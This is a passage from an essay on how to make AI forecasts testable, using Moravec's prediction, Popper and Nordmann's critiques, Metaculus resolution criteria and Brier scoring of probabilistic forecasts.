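Moravec's sentence is more awkward to test than any in the table because it says that nearly every essential function will eventually have some counterpart. To refute it, a critic would have to find functions that no machine will ever match. A supporter would have to check every essential function, and nobody has a complete list. Nobody can settle the claim without such a list and a date, and "very near" implies a date without specifying one.

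A single result can't refute a forecast stated as a probability. If someone gives a 90 percent chance that the machine will arrive by 2040 and it doesn't, that person may have been unlucky. However, a long run of results can show that the forecaster's probabilities are bad.

### Moving the criteria

Even with a date, Moravec's forecast is worded loosely enough that a defender could excuse a failure in several ways. Suppose that in 2040 engineers have good electronic gas sensors but still can't restore anyone's sense of smell. A defender could say that smell is one of the exceptions allowed by "virtually", that smell isn't "essential", or that a gas sensor is already a "counterpart" to the nose. Any of these defenses might be reasonable, but the same ones are available for almost any function, so the forecast can't be refuted if its defenders can choose among them after seeing the result.

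People can also lower the standard without noticing. In *Engineering Prophecies*, Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, considers a program that answers your email for you. He suggests that it might succeed just because people have come to expect less from one another's messages, rather than because the machine has become as clever as you.

Critics of AI can also avoid being proved wrong, by redefining a function once a machine performs it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed up the habit as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Many people thought playing chess at the highest level would take real intelligence, but after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, it became common to say that chess was only calculation.

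That change of mind was partly justified, because Deep Blue showed that a machine could win at chess by searching through enormous numbers of positions. But a critic who had said that machines couldn't play great chess should first admit that the prediction failed, and then name the ability that would be better evidence of intelligence. The same applies to a forecaster who decides in 2040 that smell was never essential.

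### Popper on predicting knowledge

Popper also had an argument that bears on the complaint about evidence. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked the idea that history follows laws that allow people to foretell its course:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history, to the extent that it depends on new knowledge.

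Popper's reason for the second step, which is the crucial one, was that we can't know today what we will discover only tomorrow. Anyone who could have explained in 1900 exactly how a transistor works would have been inventing it rather than predicting it. He thought this limit applied to calculating machines as much as to human scientists.

People can often predict that something will be discovered without knowing what it will be, just as an insurer can predict how many houses will burn down without knowing which. Moravec expected the wrong kind of components but still got computing power roughly right. If the argument ruled out every forecast that depends on future discoveries, it would rule out his. Popper himself allowed predictions of what will happen in society under certain conditions, such as an economist's forecasts.

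His distinction between laws and trends is a better objection to extrapolation. A law holds wherever its conditions are met, but a trend can last for centuries and then end within a decade because the circumstances that sustained it have changed. A forecaster who extends a trend therefore needs to explain what sustains it.

Armstrong and his coauthors suggest testing a pattern by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would have survived. They apply this test to the economist Robin Hanson's attempt to date the next great transformation from the timing of earlier ones, including farming and industry. A different climate could have changed when farming began, and industry might have come later if Europe had had little coal, so the pattern looks like an accident. Moore's law is much more robust, because it is hard to think of a small change that would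 have stopped it as long as technological civilization survived, though it may have needed a free market. Moravec's comparison between the evolution of nervous systems and the history of electronics would be as fragile as Hanson's pattern, since a different war could easily have moved the first computers by ten years.

Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish "grind", which is progress that comes reliably from hard work and money, from "insight", which requires an idea that nobody has had yet. Popper's argument has much more force against predictions of insight. They gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needs insight, and asked how anyone could predict when it would be solved. Levent Alpöge proved it with Claude twelve years later, in November 2026. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, forecasters with excellent records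 gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve any of the Millennium Prize problems that year. Those problems include the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem.

But the Navier–Stokes solution also suggests that insight can come from large amounts of routine work. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. If they all ran throughout, that is 880,000 hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent, at roughly $11 an hour. Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute as experts on the subject. Popper was right that nobody could have written out the proof in advance, but someone who had extrapolated test scores and budgets could have expected a proof of some kind, and the arrival of new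 ideas becomes easier to forecast when money can buy them.

### "If and then"

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, objected to arguments that treat a speculative forecast as a fact. *If and Then* (Nordmann 2007) describes how these arguments begin with "if" and a merely possible technology, then treat the possibility as a fact by deriving a consequence that demands attention now. For example, it is fair to say that if we could ever stop aging, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Nordmann complained that people shorten this to the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder.

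According to the draft minutes of a workshop on connecting brains to computers, paralyzed patients could send 2 bits of information a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute in 2006. The minutes suggested that at "a similar rate of progress" patients might communicate about as fast as natural speech by 2020.

The arithmetic is worse than Nordmann noticed, because the workshop's date fits neither an exponential nor a linear reading of the trend. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, or very roughly 6,400 bits by his conversion. Patients would have reached that speed in about 2013 if theirs had kept rising twentyfold every four years. If it had instead kept rising by 38 bits every four years, they would have reached only 173 bits, about four words a minute, by 2020.

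In 2023 a team at Stanford reported that a patient with electrodes in her brain had communicated at 62 words a minute. Nordmann was right to distrust the date, but the technology was closer than he suggested. He also argued that no trend leads from operating a spelling device to transmitting thoughts, because nobody knows whether a thought is the kind of thing that can be found in one person's brain. The Stanford result is compatible with that argument, because the device works from the signals the patient produces when she tries to move her mouth.

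Nordmann was less fair to Nick Bostrom, who had written that assuming AI was impossible or thousands of years away was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. Bostrom said that anyone who pictured 2050 without human-level AI was making a big assumption, so people should also consider the possibility of intelligent machines within fifty years. Nordmann accused him of treating two outcomes as equally likely merely because neither was certain. But in the passage Nordmann quotes, Bostrom only asks people to take the possibility seriously, which was good advice judging by the evidence of 2026.

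In 2008 the philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann, who had argued that ethical concern is scarce and that people shouldn't waste it on incredible futures. She said a ban on speculation would leave science without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. She thought people should attend to whatever matters most, which isn't always what is most likely. A 1 percent chance of a disaster that would kill a million people is as bad, on average, as 10,000 certain deaths, so it can deserve more attention than a minor harm that is more likely.

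Roache is right about what deserves attention, but her reply works only if people keep the 1 percent in the calculation, and Nordmann describes the mistake of leaving it out. Armin Grunwald, who studies how new technologies are assessed, takes a position between them. He accepts speculation about future technology as long as people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on. For Moravec's forecast, that means stating how likely machines are to match people, and applying that probability to any conclusion about what will happen to people afterwards.

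### The charge of faith

In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) compared belief in the singularity with belief in God. They allowed three possible grounds for believing in something momentous and unseen. A rationalist relies on deductive argument, an empiricist relies on direct perception, and a fideist believes without evidence or even against it. They thought that the arguments for a singularity within about a century failed, and that everyday observation counted against it, because a bright toddler was far better at conversation than any computer. They concluded that believers were fideists.

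The fuller paper they published with Paul Bello in 2012 makes clear that they are criticizing people's reasons for believing in the singularity, not claiming that it won't happen. The paper also argues that human-level AI isn't certain, because human minds might conceivably be more powerful than any ordinary computer. That is true, but a forecaster who gives human-level AI a 70 percent chance has already admitted that it isn't certain.

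Their classification also has little room for the ordinary evidence behind most beliefs about the future. Engineers have good reasons, from tests on steel and from similar bridges, to think a planned bridge will stand, though nobody has proved or perceived that it will. Bringsjord and Bringsjord do allow a moderate rationalist to accept an argument that falls short of proof. But then only the quality of the forecaster's argument matters, and calling the forecaster a fideist adds nothing. The evidence about toddlers has also changed, since language models now converse fluently. Anyone who counted computers' poor conversation against the singularity in 2011 should now count their fluency in its favor, though fluent conversation is still far from a runaway acceleration of progress.

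Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, compares the content of such forecasts with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. In that writing, people feel alienated from the world, hope for a heavenly new one, and expect purified bodies in which to live there. Moravec's books contain something like all three features, since he regarded the human brain as a handicap and imagined people moving into robot bodies and spreading through space. Geraci and Robinson trace this structure to ancient texts such as 4 Ezra and Paul's first letter to the Corinthians. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) applies Geraci's comparison to the "contemporary emissaries" of Moravec and Kurzweil.

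The resemblance is real, but it lies mostly in what Moravec hoped would follow from his forecast. Machines could match human abilities without purifying anyone. Geraci asks why anyone should believe the latest promises when no apocalyptic vision has yet come true, but he also grants that technological progress is importantly different because it can be measured.

The journalist David Morris is much harsher in *The Physical Impossibility of Death in the Mind of Someone Living*. He thinks that belief in imminent thinking machines comes from the fear of death, and that forecasters wanted their claims to be true before they concluded that they were. He compares them to the medieval scholars who calculated dates for the end of the world, including 1000, 1033, 1260 and 1420, and who nearly always expected it soon.

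A person's motive for a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. A patient who badly wants a drug to work may be right that it works, and a trial is the way to find out. Motive does matter when there is no such test and others have to rely on the forecaster's judgment, as Kurzweil's generous grading of his own predictions showed.

Part of Morris's charge can be tested. If fear of death influenced the dates, forecasters would tend to predict that AI would arrive just in time to save them, a pattern known as the Maes-Garreau law. Armstrong and his coauthors looked for this pattern in the 95 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala had already compared, and found no evidence of it. The cluster of dates 15 to 25 years ahead fits Morris's remark about expecting the end soon, but it could have more ordinary causes.

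Many forecasters also dread what they predict. Butler proposed destroying every machine, and some of the people who expect superhuman AI soonest are now campaigning to slow it down. Morris can account for this, because he thinks visions of apocalypse and utopia express the same terror. But if hope and dread both count as signs of faith, it is hard to see what a forecaster could feel that would count against his diagnosis. Popper similarly complained that the theories of Freud, on whom Morris draws, seemed able to explain both a man who drowned a child and a man who gave his life to save one.

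### Sorting predictions and testing them

A better way to tell faith from forecasting is to ask what the forecaster would accept as evidence that the forecast had failed. Armstrong and colleagues count any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction and sort predictions into four types. The table gives an example of each type from their paper and an observation that would count against it.

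| Type | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline or outcome | AI will pass Turing's test by 2000 | The date passes without it |
| Scenario | If human-level AI is cheap to run and easy to copy, it will cause mass unemployment | Such AI exists and most people keep their jobs |
| Plan | Scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer will produce AI | Someone does this and it doesn't work |
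| Issue or general statement | Nobody can build AI without a fundamentally new understanding of knowledge | Someone builds it without one |

Moravec's work contains all four. His date for human-level robots is a timeline, the argument from competition is a scenario, the four generations of robots are a plan, and "the rest is mere jelly" is a general statement about what a person is. Evidence for one may be irrelevant to another. Computing became cheap when he predicted it would, but nobody can test the scenario until machines can do most of what people do.

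The scheme also sorts predictions by method. A causal model derives a result from its causes, while a non-causal model extends a pattern without explaining it. The "outside view" predicts that a case will turn out as similar cases did. The remaining methods are philosophical argument, expert judgment and non-expert judgment. Most forecasts mix several. Moravec extended a cost curve, which is a non-causal model, but he also had to judge that 100 million MIPS would be enough. The curve makes his date look precise, but the date's accuracy depends on that judgment.

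Some claims need work before anyone can test them. Lucas argued that machines can't match minds because of Gödel's theorem, but he didn't specify any limit on what a machine could do. Armstrong and his coauthors use the intuition behind his argument to derive a weaker prediction, that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI. That prediction has done badly, since language models can now discuss self-referential sentences, including Gödel's, without any special trouble. Another argument they examine proves that no intelligence can outperform all others in every possible circumstance. This is compatible with a machine that beats every person in every situation that people will ever meet. They warn against deriving predictions from arguments to score points, because it is easy to extract a foolish prediction from an opponent and a safe one from a friend.

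They also draw on research into expert judgment, which finds that experts do well on tasks that repeat, give quick feedback and can be broken into parts. Human-level AI will arrive at most once, and feedback on the forecasts takes decades, but forecasters can still break the problem into parts.

The scheme is better at making forecasts checkable than at picking the right one. In 1955 four researchers proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College, where ten people would spend two months working on machines that could use language, form concepts and improve themselves. The organizers were the best experts available, they divided the problem sensibly, and they expected a significant advance in at least one area. Dreyfus was a philosopher with no background in computing. Every sign of reliability in the scheme favored the Dartmouth researchers, but Armstrong and his coauthors admit that Dreyfus's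 forecast was better. Their paper also repeats the mistaken finding that experts and non-experts predicted similar dates, though the scheme doesn't depend on it.

### Moravec's sentence as ten questions

The Metaculus question on general AI, Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), is a useful model for turning a vague forecast into one that people can settle. It comes with resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether a forecast came true. A copy on the prediction market Manifold gives them in full. Besides surviving two hours of hostile questioning, a single system has to:

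- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent kit, from written instructions
- average at least 90 percent on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75 percent in every subject
- solve at least 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt
- be unified enough to explain its answers, or to report its progress while it builds the car

A model Ferrari is a good choice because it leaves little room for dispute about whether it is finished. It is still a narrow test of manual skill, since a kit has few parts as awkward to handle as a pair of trousers. The test also requires only one successful demonstration, so a robot could pass after repeated failures.

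The exam criterion is also flawed because the exam itself contains errors. Researchers who checked it in 2024 found errors in more than half of the virology questions they examined, so a system that always gave the right answer might not reach 75 percent in that subject. Fixed tests also go out of date. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* points out that developers tune their models to published questions, at least indirectly, and proposes that judges design new tasks and keep them secret until the test.

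The criteria must also specify who decides. The Metaculus question can resolve through a direct demonstration, a "confident credible statement" by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. Relying on the developers takes little effort, but it lets people who would profit from a yes decide the outcome.

Because the Metaculus question has fixed criteria, shifts in its median forecast show changes in forecasters' opinions rather than in their definitions. The median was April 2030 in early 2025 and October 2033 by October 2025. In March 2026, according to Longterm Wiki, it was September 2032.

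The table applies the same approach to Moravec's sentence. He expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, so the deadline is December 31, 2038. The list of functions replaces "essential", and the required standards replace "counterpart". "Virtually" means that at least nine of the ten questions must resolve yes. Living tissue doesn't count as a machine.

| Function | Resolves yes if, by the deadline, |
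|---|---|
| Office work | one AI system completes 100 week-long jobs from randomly chosen occupations, and employers who don't know who did the work accept it as often as a typical professional's |
| Learning a job | an AI system spends three months in a job that is new to it and improves as much as a typical new employee |
| Housework | one model of robot completes 95 of 100 chores, without help, in homes it has never entered |
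| Personal care | robots lift, wash and dress frail people on 10,000 mornings and injure no more of them than human carers do |
| Making machines | a factory builds and repairs robots for a year with nobody inside |
| Pumping blood | half of the patients given an artificial heart are alive with it five years later |
| Filtering blood | half of the patients given a wearable or implanted kidney are alive five years later without other dialysis |
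| Liver function | a device keeps half of a group of patients with no working liver alive for a year |
| Hearing | typical implant users follow speech in a noisy room as well as other people their age |
| Sight | typical users of an implant for blindness can read ordinary newsprint |

Other people would choose different functions and thresholds, which is fine as long as they choose before the results are in. The first five questions concern work and the last five concern the body, so anyone who thinks Moravec meant only the functions a society needs can score the first five alone. Writing the criteria also reveals consequences that are not obvious from the original sentence. For example, surgeons would have to implant the heart by the end of 2033 for it to pass by the deadline.

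Criteria can fail because they depend on somebody's decision rather than the event being forecast. Daily Baltic reports that OpenAI has said it won't seek the $1 million prize for its Navier–Stokes solution. A forecast that AI would win the prize might therefore never come true, even though AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem. A good artificial liver could also fail the test above because no hospital had run the trial. The judges would need money to run tests themselves, or permission to rely on the closest evidence available.

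### Grading a probability

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to grade forecasts that give probabilities. Write the probability as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is the square of the difference:

score = (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 1. A forecaster who always says 50 percent gets 0.25 every time.

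The forecasters who gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026 score (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025. Todd, who gave 7 percent for a similar result by the end of 2027, scores (0.07 − 1)² = 0.8649. Squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If AI had solved nothing, they would have scored 0.0025 and 0.0049.

Forecasters also get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Lower scores are better. Suppose you think an event has a 70 percent chance. If you say 70 percent, your expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If you exaggerate and say 100 percent, it is 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30, and if you hedge and say 50 percent, it is 0.25.

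One bad score proves little, because events with a 5 percent chance sometimes happen. A forecaster who gives each of twenty events a 5 percent chance should expect one to occur, for an average score of 0.0475. If five occur, the average rises to 0.2275, which is worse than the 0.1875 the forecaster would have scored by giving each event a 25 percent chance.

Suppose that by 2038 all five questions about work have resolved yes and all five about the body have resolved no. Here is how four imaginary forecasters would do.

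| Forecaster | Probability for each work question | Probability for each body question | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 90% | 90% | 0.41 |
| Skeptic | 20% | 20% | 0.34 |
| Undecided | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Someone who treats work and the body differently | 85% | 25% | 0.04 |

The skeptic would have scored worse than someone who gave even odds on every question, even though Moravec's sentence would be false under the nine-out-of-ten rule and the skeptic might claim to have been right.

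Readers should still treat the average with care, because the ten questions aren't independent. One advance in robotic hands could settle the questions about housework, personal care and the robot factory together, so a single event might make a forecaster look much better or worse. Forecasters could also answer the same questions for 2028 and every two years after that, which would give a first result before 2038. Their early scores would show whose later probabilities deserve more trust.
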